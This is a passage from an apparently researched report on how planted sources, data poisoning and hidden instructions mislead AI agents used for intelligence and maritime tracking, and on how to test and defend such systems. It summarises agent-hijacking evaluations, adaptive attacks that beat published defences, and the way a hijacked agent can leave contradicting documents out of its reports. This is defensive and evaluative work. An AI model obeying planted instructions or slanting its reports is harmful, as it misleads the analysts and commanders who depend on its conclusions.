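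Customers of commercial tracking and imagery products can be deceived in the same way as a Western navy. In September 2020, a tracking product that relied on AIS would have wrongly placed HMS Queen Elizabeth off Ireland. US forces could exploit an adversary's dependence on such products without forging anything, by turning off transmitters or moving after an image has been taken. Asked about adversaries passing intelligence to Iran, Hegseth said that "we move things around". Planting false tracks would be riskier, because US forces and their allies may buy the same data for their own systems.

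### When combining sensors helps

*Data fusion* means combining reports from several sensors before deciding what is there. The Cipher Brief, a US security publication, describes how a radar satellite can find a ship at night with its AIS switched off, and an optical satellite can then identify its type. An adversary who wants to hide the ship has to defeat both satellites.

Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of fooling each of three sensors, and the system goes with the majority. If the sensors fail independently, the attacker fools at least two of them 10.4 per cent of the time. But suppose two of the three are products that resell the same ship-tracking data. They always agree, so they always outvote the third, and the attacker's chance of fooling the system rises to 20 per cent, the same as if the agency had bought only one feed.

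The simulated sailing boats spread in this way, from one public site to several services. Feeds with separate owners and receivers can also fail together. Jamming in the Gulf can corrupt AIS and ADS-B at the same time, because ships and aircraft both rely on satellite navigation. A radar satellite doesn't rely on the position a ship broadcasts, so it is a better check on AIS than a second AIS supplier.

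Sensors can also fail together without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues at RAND examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three types of sensor failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement. The researchers recommend that a fusion system keep a history of each object, regardless of its current label.

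A match between radar and AIS can confirm that a ship is there, but the ship's name still comes from the AIS broadcast. If a smuggler transmitted another ship's identity, a real radar detection would be matched to a false name. Krohley, a consultant who works with governments on intelligence, argues in *Anchoring Intelligence* (2025) that military AI needs structured reports from people on the ground. An observer on the quay can read the name on the hull, but can also be bribed or mistaken.

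Disagreement between feeds can be more informative than a combined answer. On 24 September 2026 the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), a naval information office for merchant shipping, reported that independent tracking data showed fewer than 10 ships a day crossing the Strait of Hormuz, while US Navy data showed about 30. A program that averaged daily counts of 9 and 30 would report about 20, which neither source supports. More likely, many ships were crossing with their AIS transponders switched off, and an analyst could see that only if the system displayed both figures.

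## Testing a system against manipulated sources

Most of the probabilities in a planner's risk table are guesses, but a test can measure two of them: how often the system uses planted material, and how often a reviewer misses it. The planner asks the system the same questions twice, first with clean sources and then with a known falsehood added, and compares the results.

### Building the test

1. Choose a few decisions where a false conclusion would do serious harm, such as whether to board a ship.
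2. Write questions that feed those decisions and whose answers the testers already know.
3. Copy the system and its sources into a sealed environment, cut off from the live web and from working databases.
4. Run each question several times on the clean copy.
5. Restore the copy, plant one falsehood per question, and run the questions again.
6. Compare the answers, and what analysts conclude from them.

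The sealed copy protects other people, because a false page on the live web could mislead another agency's system and a false cable in a working archive could remain there after the test. The copy also makes the test repeatable. Palmieri and colleagues warn that open sources disappear or change after collection, and found that none of the studies they reviewed kept snapshots. Restoring the copy before each run matters most for agents with memory, which could otherwise carry a falsehood from an attacked run into a clean one.

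The second step is the hardest, because intelligence agencies often don't know the true answers to their current questions. Testers can use closed cases, but those may be in a model's training data. The model would then answer from memory and appear harder to mislead than it is.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided this problem by inventing the subject matter. They generated four imaginary worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions about the events and laws in them. They put each question to GPT-5 four times without letting it search, and dropped any question it got right at least twice, which left 587 questions.

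Six models, all now old, answered these questions by searching the invented websites. In half the runs, the software put one false article at the top of the first search results. In one example, at least four articles gave the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million, while the false article gave it as $8.7 million and called the true figure a mistake. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent when a false article was present. GPT-5 was free to look further, but it used its search and reading tools about as often with the false article (6.6 times per question) as without it (6.5).

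People using the same search tool scored 98 per cent on clean sources and 93 per cent with the false article, so the questions were answerable. The check used only 50 questions, all from one world. It isn't clear how the researchers counted, because no number of correct answers out of 50 gives 93 per cent.

A planner who copies this design should also test false documents placed where the agency's own search software would rank them, because the top of the first page is probably the best position an attacker could hope for. A third set of runs, with a harmless document in the false document's position, would show how much of the damage comes from the falsehood and how much from disturbing the search results.

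### What to measure

Suppose the testers ask the naval agent 100 questions, each ten times with clean sources and ten times with a falsehood planted in the sources. The results below are invented.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean sources | Clean runs with the right answer | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Attack success rate | Attacked runs that reach the planted conclusion | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
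| Attacks flagged | Attacked runs that warn the reader about the planted source | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| False alarms | Clean runs that give such a warning | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Change in the reader's judgement | Analysts who accept the planted conclusion after reading an attacked report, compared with those who read a clean one | 35% against 10% |

Any of these figures can mislead on its own. An agent that never answers has an attack success rate of zero. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the accuracy of a small model called o4-mini fell by only 0.3 percentage points under attack, because it started at only 0.3 per cent.

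A fall in accuracy also differs from an attack success rate, since an agent may give a wrong answer that the attacker didn't want. Shah and Ozgur's automatic grader therefore separately recorded whether an answer was right and whether it matched the planted claim. Testers should also look for the planted claim in the clean runs. If the naval agent wrongly names Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a ship's owner in 20 of 1,000 clean runs, the attack accounts for only 28 of the 30 percentage points.

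The most useful measure may be the number of attacks that succeed without triggering a warning. If 300 attacks succeeded and 60 of them triggered a warning, the other 240 would produce answers that looked ordinary to the analyst. False alarms limit how sensitive the warnings can be. At 10,000 clean questions a month, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce 500 needless warnings, and analysts would soon stop reading them.

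An average success rate can hide the most serious failures. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether hidden instructions could make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an average success rate of 57 per cent. But the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and some succeeded far more often than others. Attacks that made the agent run a malicious program were dangerous and often succeeded. A planner should therefore report results for a watch list separately from those for a boarding, even if the average looks acceptable.

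### Why ordinary safety tests miss the problem

Developers' safety tests mostly check whether a model will write something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, or do something harmful, such as deleting files. A well-sourced report that names the wrong owner of a ship contains nothing that a safety filter looks for. Shah and Ozgur point out that SafeArena, a test for agents that browse the web, checks whether they carry out harmful tasks but doesn't check whether they resist deception.

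Tests of general ability also fail to detect poisoning, as the backdoor experiments showed. Hershkovitz writes that an effective poisoning attack changes a model's accuracy on clean test data by no more than about 1 per cent.

Testers can find out whether someone has shaped a model's view of a subject only by asking about that subject, so they will miss manipulation on subjects they don't think to include. They also have to ask in more than one way. Tian and Rizoiu's work on false capital cities showed that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still choose wrongly when it has to use the fact. Testers can therefore ask for a briefing or a recommendation as well as the fact, repeat the questions in the languages an adversary publishes in, and compare the answers with those of an earlier version of the model. A difference between versions doesn't prove manipulation, since the newer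 one may have learned of recent events, but it shows testers where to look.

### What a result of zero proves

If the naval agent withstands 300 attacks without a failure, the true attack success rate may still be above zero. An agent that fails against 1 per cent of such attacks would have a 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, chance of withstanding all 300. The planner can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

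If adversaries attack 200 of the agent's queries a month, a 1 per cent failure rate means an average of two failures a month. That is too many if each one could send a boarding party to the wrong ship. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent, or one failure every five months, takes about 3,000 attempted attacks without a success.

The calculation also requires 300 independent attempts. Suppose the testers wrote only 30 attacks and ran each ten times. If the agent responds to a given attack much the same way every time, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 attempts. Thirty attempts without a failure are compatible with a true rate of 9.5 per cent, or 19 failures a month. Repeated runs show how much an agent's answers vary, but they can't replace new questions and attacks.

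### Attackers who adapt

Even the limit of 1 per cent holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test. A test using 300 attacks from a published collection shows how the system handles that collection, but a real attacker whose first attempt fails will write a different attack.

CAISI tested an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks unusually well. The strongest known attack hijacked it 11 per cent of the time. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The success rate rose to 81 per cent. At 200 attacked queries a month, that increase would raise the number of successful attacks from 22 to 162.

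The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces they had not been designed for, so an outsider might succeed without knowing an agency's set-up in detail. When the testers tried each of the five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

Defences sold or published as solutions have fared no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, some against hidden instructions and some against users trying to get round a model's safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, whose attacks succeeded in every scenario, including ones where a fixed set of known attacks had failed completely.

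These rates are not forecasts for a government system. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, while a foreign service attacking a classified network would have to guess at much of its design. The models tested are now old, and both studies measured whether models were hijacked or broke rules, not whether they treated a planted falsehood as true. But the attacker's advantage comes from revising the attack, and someone who writes false port records can also revise them.

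An attacker can also revise attacks on a different model from the one the agency uses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in the Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Some attacks refined on the best commercial model would therefore probably work on an agency's older one.

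The planner of a test can have a separate team attack the system, tell the team how the defence works, and let it revise its attacks after every failure. The team should develop its attacks on one set of questions and measure them on another, as CAISI did, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky document. The report should state how hard the team tried, because readers learn much more from "no successes in 300 attempts by four people who had three weeks and full knowledge of the defence" than from "no successes in 300 attempts". The team should repeat the test after any change to the model, the sources or the defence.

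### Tests that include the analyst

A false answer does little harm if the analyst rejects it, so the test has to include people. In one simple design, testers ask analysts for their judgement, give half of them a report based on clean sources and the other half a report based on attacked ones, and then ask again. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines two suitable measures. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that people followed, and underreliance is the share of its right decisions that they did not follow. Testers need both, because training analysts to distrust everything will reduce overreliance but make the system pointless.

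There is little published evidence on intelligence analysts. Palmieri and colleagues describe a test in which ten threat hunters, specialists who look for intruders in computer networks, judged fake threat reports to be true about as often as genuine ones. The fakes came from GPT-2, a very old model, and fakes from today's models would read better. Ten people are too few to establish a precise rate. By the calculation used above, even if all ten had rejected a fake, the true acceptance rate could have been as high as 26 per cent.

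The evidence on future officers is better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. Each cadet then usually received advice, labelled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

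Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

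Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious waste of a good system. That figure is doubtful. They say it covers only trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are close to the roughly 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice had counted. If those rounds were all counted, many of the "rejections" may have been cases where people were right the first time and kept their answer.

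The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). This is sensible if the testing was good, but announcing a successful test may also make analysts more likely to accept the system's remaining errors.

The experiment's results apply more to quick identification than to intelligence reports. The cadets could check each easy picture against a guide, but an analyst who reads that a ship belongs to the Revolutionary Guard has no such simple check. The experiment also could not show whether people notice when an AI leaves something out, as a hijacked agent might do in a report.

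A medical study comes closer to the conditions of a source attack, because the AI's answers came with citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 responses. Physicians who had been right on their own resisted wrong advice 92 per cent of the time when they judged that no cited source supported it, but only 35 per cent of the time when they judged that at least one did. Nobody had planted those sources, and wrong answers with a supporting source may also have been more plausible in other ways. Still, a planted document provides this kind of support, so testers should let analysts open the citations instead of showing them only the answer.

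The way people receive a system's answer also seems to affect how much they rely on it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used 122 questions, people who saw a model's suggestions adopted them 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. People who instead worked through parts of the question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same overreliance. The West Point cadets, who had to commit to an answer before hearing the advice, were misled much less often, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Adding an explanation is less promising. *From Text to Trust* compared three ways of presenting an AI's recommendation, two of which included a language model's written analysis, and found no significant difference in how well people judged when to rely on it.

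Hershkovitz recommends that agencies use such tests to learn how analysts behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. The participants should be the analysts who will use the system, working at their normal pace, since people who know they are looking for a fake will read more carefully than usual.

### What governments have tested in public

Government institutes publish tests, but mostly of commercial models on simulated tasks. CAISI has reported that agents using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than those using leading US models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) ran a joint test of agent safety to develop common methods, with institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere taking part.

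Academic tests of military decisions have a different gap. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three language models in an invented crisis and compared the legal risk and civilian harm in their choices. The scenario did not simulate uncertain information, so it didn't test whether the models could recognise a false report. The researchers also caution that their results don't predict the behaviour of models tuned for military use.

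None of these tests covers an agency's own document store, tools, tuned model and staff working together, although the success of a source attack would depend on that combination. For open-source intelligence, Palmieri and colleagues found no shared public benchmark, and none of the agent studies they reviewed had tested whether human review catches the agents' errors. Agencies may well have run tests of the whole system in secret. They could still publish the number of attempts, the attackers' time and knowledge, and the share of false conclusions that got past an analyst, without naming any sources.

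## Protecting sources and checking conclusions

Once tests have shown which attacks succeed, a planner can try to stop them before the system reads a document, while it reads, or after it has drafted a conclusion. A defence at one of these points usually doesn't fully protect the others. For example, a signature can show that nobody altered a port record on its way to the naval agent, but the clerk who wrote the record may have lied.

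### Before the system reads

Hershkovitz describes systems that join provenance records, which show who has handled each document, into a graph linking sources, processing steps and outputs. After an attack, investigators can follow the graph from a false port record to every answer that used it. The graph also deters insiders, who know that someone could trace a change back to them. The graph is expensive because a busy system generates huge amounts of record-keeping data. Each provenance record starts only when the agency collects the document, so if an officer saves a news article that repeats a Telegram post, the record will show the officer and the news site but not the post.

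Digitally signing a document lets readers detect alterations. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character or pixel. The software then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the publisher's matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

A valid signature proves where an image came from but doesn't prove that it is accurate. The Tehran Times could have signed its fake satellite image of a US base, and the signature would have shown only that the image came from the newspaper. Honest publishers can also sign material that they don't realize is wrong. If the French agency that passed on SalamPix's war photographs had signed them, Der Spiegel's software would have found nothing wrong.

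Signing stops someone from impersonating a publisher or secretly editing a stored cable, unless the attacker has stolen the key. Hashes alone can stop the expired-domain attack on datasets that are lists of web addresses. Hershkovitz notes that researchers could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of a dataset this way for about $60. If the list includes each page's hash, software can reject any page that has changed, although this also excludes honest pages whose owners have corrected a typing error.

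According to Hershkovitz, signing and tamper-proof logs work poorly with large volumes of data and real-time data, and a log that nobody can erase may conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. Accepting only signed material would be a bigger problem for an agency, because it would lose most local newspapers and almost every video from a witness's phone.

Lists of sources are simpler. A blocklist bars known bad sites, but it always lags behind the attacker, who can register a new domain in minutes. The new site can feed false pages to AI systems until somebody finds it, works out who runs it and sends out an updated list. A blocklist of the first five Pravda domains that VIGINUM identified would have covered less than 3 per cent of the 182 domains and subdomains that the American Sunlight Project knew of a year later. Blocking a site also leaves other sites free to carry the same story,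 and it can hide propaganda from analysts whose job is to study it.

An approved list admits only sites that staff have vetted. This blocks an unknown site from its first day, but it also blocks the small local outlet that first reports a coup. False material can still arrive through an approved site. Hershkovitz reports that CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian one. An agency might reasonably approve Wikipedia for the history of shipping but not for the war in Ukraine, so the list should approve sites by subject and language.

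A dated snapshot, which is a copy of a page at a known time, shows a reviewer what the system read even if the owner has since changed or deleted the page. But a snapshot of Wikipedia can also preserve a false edit made just before it was taken. To reduce this risk, the agency can vary when it takes snapshots or accept only edits that have remained in place for a week. Waiting gives volunteer editors a chance to remove false edits, but it also delays accurate updates about recent events.

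Software can also screen documents for anything unusual before they enter a store. Hershkovitz describes such screening as cheap and effective against crude attacks, but skilled attackers write material that looks normal. Strict screening also removes rare but genuine documents, and in intelligence work a report unlike all the others may be the first warning of an armed attack.

### While the system reads

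Training alone doesn't reliably stop a model from following instructions in the documents it reads, so a stricter design uses two models. One reads the outside document but has no tools and can only fill in a form with details such as a ship's name, its owner and a date. The other plans the work and uses the tools, but sees only the completed form.

Hidden instructions can then reach the model with the tools only if they fit on the form, so ordinary software should reject an entry for "owner" that is three sentences long. However, the form leaves out anything its designers did not foresee, such as a cable's warning that its informant has lied before. The design also does not catch false statements, so if the document names the wrong owner, the form will too.

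Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage when other defences fail. To leak an analyst's question, a hijacked agent needs access to the question, instructions from an outsider, and a way to send data out. A planner can prevent the leak by removing any one of these. The naval headquarters could have one agent search the web for ships on a general list and a second agent, with no web connection, compare the results with classified reporting. The second agent may still read instructions hidden in the results, but it would have no way to send the classified material out.

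An agent's permissions can also change during a task. For example, an agent that has just opened an outside page could lose permission to save notes to memory until a person approves them. This slows work, and staff who see 200 approval requests a day will soon approve them without reading. Permission limits also cannot protect the report itself.

The third defence is to have the model answer from each document separately, then combine the answers. Suppose the naval agent retrieves ten passages about a ship's owner. If the model reads them together, hidden instructions in one passage can affect how it treats the other nine. If the software instead gives each passage to a separate run of the model, a malicious passage can corrupt only its own answer. A simple program then counts the answers. If it chooses the majority answer, an attacker must control six of the ten passages.

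The result depends on how the program counts answers. Suppose four passages name the same false owner, three name the true Greek owner and three do not mention ownership. If the program accepts the most common answer, it picks the false owner by four votes to three. If it requires six matching answers, neither owner qualifies, and the agent has to reply that it does not know.

Voting strengthens whichever side already has more of the passages. If each of the ten places has an independent 30 per cent chance of going to a planted passage, the attacker gets six or more about 5 per cent of the time. If the chance is 80 per cent, the attacker gets six or more 97 per cent of the time. In real searches the chances are not independent, because a page that ranks well for one question tends to rank well for similar ones, but the direction of the effect is the same.

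In a data void, the attacker may control all ten passages, and the vote for the false answer will be unanimous. That answer may even look better supported than a true answer about a famous event, because honest reports usually differ in some details. Complete agreement among obscure pages is therefore a reason to check them.

Isolation also takes more computing, because the system runs the model ten times instead of once. And it works poorly for questions that require combining documents. If one document names the company that owns a ship and another names the person who controls that company, neither is enough on its own to show who controls the ship.

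### What Directives 203 and 206 require

Once the system has drafted a conclusion, someone has to check the information it is based on. US intelligence agencies already have rules for this. After a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of analysis, according to the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024).

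Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. The table shows the rules that matter most for source attacks.

| Directive | What it asks for | How a machine-written report can fall short |
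|---|---|---|
| 203 | A description of each source's quality, including its age, possible bias and possible deception | The model has the page's text but may know nothing about who runs the site |
| 203 | The likelihood of a conclusion, and the reasons for the analyst's confidence | The model writes "moderate confidence" with no assessment behind it |
| 203 | A clear separation between information and judgement | The report states facts and guesses in the same tone |
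| 203 | An assessment of other plausible explanations | The model adds alternatives after settling on an answer |
| 206 | A citation to the "most original source" in a usable form | The report cites the copy that the search found |
| 206 | A summary of which sources really corroborate each other (encouraged, not compulsory) | The report counts copies as corroboration |
| 206 | A record of any changeable source, kept for at least a year | The log keeps the link but not the page |

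None of these rules requires a human author, so in principle they fit machine-written reports well. But Directive 206 applies only to types of product that an agency has designated and distributes externally. It does not cover a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen until someone puts that answer into such a product.

The harder problem is enforcing the rules. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that they worked because a reviewer could ask the author which source supported a sentence and which explanations the author had rejected. A machine-written report can have the right form even if nobody matched its claims to sources or considered other explanations. The article recommends that reports give a source for every claim and a reason for every confidence level, and mark which statements are retrieved facts and which are the model's inferences, so that readers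 can check them. A bibliography is not enough, because it doesn't show which source supports which claim.

The article argues for its three requirements and reports no tests, but they are sensible. However, a model can fill in all three plausibly without having checked anything. Software should therefore take the source of each claim from the system's retrieval log, and a person should open a sample of those sources to see whether they support the claims.

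ODNI issued a citation standard in December 2024 that covers public and commercial data, including material from generative AI, and tells agencies to share as little "unevaluated" open-source data as they can, Federal News Network reports. The standard applies both to reports based only on open sources and to those that combine several kinds of intelligence, according to MeriTalk.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025), the main guidance from that year, requires agencies to design AI, "when relevant", so that staff can meet Directives 203 and 206. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable", and staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Such a notice could have warned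 commanders about the report on the Chinese ship.

However, the directive exempts free public AI tools from all but its risk management rules if the agency has not modified them and staff use them lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. This is a large gap, because the labelling rule may not cover an analyst who asks such a chatbot for background on a shipping company, and these tools are also the most likely to be missing from a source inventory.

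Newer measures deal more with testing and adoption than with sourcing. In December 2025 Congress amended the law to require testing standards for intelligence AI in proportion to risk, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. In March 2026 Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI. Michael Ellis of the CIA has said that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*.

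### Five citations and one anonymous post

Directives 203 and 206 call for original sources and real corroboration, but neither gives a method for deciding whether two pages share an origin. An invented example shows how an analyst might decide this. The naval agent writes, "The *Calder Bay* almost certainly took on missile parts on 2 March. Five sources confirm this." The analyst opens all five sources.

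| Citation | What the analyst finds | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regional news site, 3 March | Credits "maritime sources" and links to a shipping blog | Citation 2 |
| 2. Shipping blog, 2 March | Shows a screenshot of a social media post | The post |
| 3. Turkish news site, 4 March | Names no source, but misspells the ship as *Calder Bey*, as citation 1 does | Citation 1 |
| 4. Think tank bulletin, 6 March | Has a footnote to the regional news site | Citation 1 |
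| 5. Embassy cable, 7 March | Summarises the Turkish article and the bulletin | Citations 3 and 4 |

All five documents the agent cited lead back to one post by an anonymous account that was four days old. The post's photograph shows some crates but no ship. The documents are real and the agent described their contents accurately, so an ordinary citation check would have passed the report. The embassy cable is the most misleading of the five because it looks like separate government reporting.

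There is therefore only one independent origin. With the 5 per cent starting chance and the likelihood ratio of 4 used earlier, five separate observations would raise the chance that the ship is carrying missile parts to 98 per cent, but one raises it only to 17 per cent. A post from an anonymous new account probably deserves a ratio lower than 4. If the post is only 1.5 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the chance rises only to 7 per cent.

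Directive 203 assigns words to ranges of probability. "Almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent, so counting origins moves the conclusion from near the top of the scale to near the bottom. The exact weight of the post matters much less, since 7 and 17 per cent are both "very unlikely". The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because they measure different things. A corrected report might read:

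> An anonymous post claims that the *Calder Bay* took on missile parts on 2 March. Four publications and an embassy cable repeat the claim without adding any observation. The ship is very unlikely to be carrying missile parts. We have low confidence in this judgement, because nobody has identified the poster or obtained an image of the loading.

The first two sentences give information and the last two give a judgement, so a commander can see what would change the judgement. A satellite image of the quay on 2 March could do more to change it than fifty further articles.

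Software can do much of the tracing by following links, sorting pages by date and looking for shared errors. It will miss some copies, because translation and rewording hide them and publishers can backdate pages. If a trail ends at a deleted page, it is safest to assume that it leads to the same origin as the others until someone shows otherwise. Even a careful count gives only the maximum number of independent origins. An attacker could write five eyewitness accounts that appear to have separate origins, and analysts could discover this only by learning who was behind them.

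A single anonymous post can be true, and many real events first become public that way. The analyst should therefore ask for a satellite image to check the claim instead of deleting it.

### Narrow sources or wide ones

Directive 203 requires analysis based on all available sources, and a strict list of approved sources excludes most of them. How much this matters depends on the harm from a missed event compared with the harm from a false report. Suppose 100 events of interest happen in a month. An agent that reads the open web finds 90 of them and reports ten that never happened. An agent limited to approved sources finds 60 and reports two that never happened. Using the list avoids eight false reports but misses 30 more events, so it is better only if a false report does more than 3.75 times as much harm as a missed event.

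A false report is a nuisance to a watch officer who can check it within an hour, but missing a mobilisation could be a disaster. For a commander about to board a ship, acting on a false report is worse than missing a true one. A system can therefore set different source requirements for each. Any source could raise an alert, while an order to act would require a claim that someone had traced to at least one known and credible origin. An attacker can still flood the watch officer with alerts, so the agency needs a way to put the most serious ones first.

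### How far to rely on human review

The best argument for human review is that people can use information the system does not have. An analyst can telephone a naval attaché, remember that an informant lied last year, or ask who would gain if the ship were stopped. A person may also notice an attack that no filter was built to catch. Experienced analysts apparently caught the error about the Chinese ship. Directive 505 also makes staff, not software, accountable for the result.

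The most obvious argument against checking every citation is the time it takes. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a report and an agent can draft it in two minutes. If tracing each citation takes ten minutes, checking a report with 12 citations takes two hours, about half of the time saved. With 40 citations, checking takes six hours and 40 minutes, which is longer than writing the report by hand. The Cipher Brief notes that analysts can already get correlations from machines in seconds, but then wait hours or days for validation, coordination or approval.

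Late analysis can be worthless. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the standards date from a time when information was scarce and secret. Its example is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps for the US government and was taking in 70,000 data points a second in 2023, or about 6 billion a day. At that volume, people can review selected conclusions but not all the inputs.

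Review is also less reliable than it sounds. In the experiments described earlier, people often accepted wrong advice, and physicians resisted it much less when a cited source seemed to support it. The same falsehood can mislead both reviewer and machine because, as Hershkovitz points out, both draw on resources such as Wikipedia. A second reviewer helps only if they use different evidence. If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of planted claims and their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent get past both. But if both rely on the same five pages about the *Calder Bay*, the second will miss almost everything the first missed.

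The evidence supports reviewing fewer claims more thoroughly. A report with 40 citations may contain only two claims that would change the decision if they were false, and tracing those takes 20 minutes. The reviewer should have at least one source the agent did not use, time to consult it, and the authority to stop the report. It also helps to show the reviewer what the agent retrieved but did not cite, since a hijacked agent may have left out a document that contradicts the report. The remaining claims can go out labelled as unchecked, though readers may ignore the label once the report has been copied a few times.

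It is safer to choose claims for human review by their consequences than to let software choose them, because an attacker may learn what the software looks for and make a decisive claim seem routine. A person would review any claim that supports a ship boarding or a strike, however ordinary it looks, along with a few claims picked at random.

Urgency makes all this harder. When a crisis leaves no time for full sourcing, ODNI allows an agency to distribute a report first and reissue it with citations as soon as feasible, within 30 days. That is reasonable for a background assessment, but a boarding operation would be over long before the citations arrived. An attacker who times a false report for a crisis would therefore face the weakest checks. Even when the full list of sources has to wait, the one or two claims that justify the use of force should not go out until someone has traced them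 to their sources.

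## Responding to a suspected attack during a crisis

Tracing a report to its origins takes time, and in a crisis officials may have to decide before anyone has finished. In CEPA's imagined ceasefire violation, a dozen senior officials in Washington watch an AI system confirm on screen that an adversary's forces crossed a demarcation line overnight. Sensor data suggests that artillery has moved, a video appears to show explosions near civilian infrastructure, and several verification streams agree. Every item could be false, but if the report is true, the negotiations will almost certainly collapse and the officials may send troops.

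The agreement between the information streams is the most dangerous part, because doubt normally restrains governments. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, points out that states often hesitate to escalate because they distrust their own intelligence about an adversary. When all the streams agree, officials may stop hesitating, even if every stream repeats the same source.

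### From first alert to decision

Jan and Perdue suggest asking whether the information is outdated, whether the sources are independent, and whether thousands of AI-generated articles created the apparent consensus. The table turns these questions into checks. The times, and the details of the case that follows, are invented.

| Stage | Who checks what | Channel independent of the AI system | What would settle the question |
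|---|---|---|---|
| First alert (0–10 minutes) | The watch officer lists the items behind the alert, with their dates and origins | A telephone call to the unit that runs the sensors | Nothing yet, though an old date can eliminate an item |
| Raw evidence (10–40 minutes) | Sensor crews read their own instruments, and imagery analysts trace the video | The instruments' own displays, before any software combines them | A measured position on one side of the line or the other |
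| Witnesses (20–60 minutes) | A liaison officer calls the ceasefire monitors | A person who can see the road | A monitor at each possible crossing point |
| The other side (30–90 minutes) | A senior officer asks for an explanation | The military hotline | Access for monitors, since a denial alone proves little |
| Decision | The official in charge weighs the cost of waiting longer | A summary written by someone who has not used the system | A fresh satellite image, if one can arrive in time |

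Suppose a watch officer receives an alert backed by three sources of verification: an AI agent that monitors the news, a second agent that checks the first one's work, and a commercial service that analyses video. Both agents relied on the same regional news site, so the second agent's agreement adds no independent evidence.

The sensor crew confirm by telephone that guns moved in the night, but their instruments place the guns four kilometres behind the line. The AI system had used a map made before the ceasefire agreement moved the line, much as US records still listed the school in Minab as a military site. The imagery analysts can't match the buildings in the video to any in the area or say whether the video is fake.

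Analysts who suspect an attack would gain little by asking another chatbot. *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (Huo and Hagen, 2025) reports that during the fighting in June 2025, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether war footage was authentic and got contradictory answers. When the NPR reporters sent images to other chatbots, OpenAI's and Google's made mistakes, and Anthropic's replied that it couldn't authenticate the images either way. Today's models may do better, but a chatbot that searches the same web as the first system is not an independent channel.

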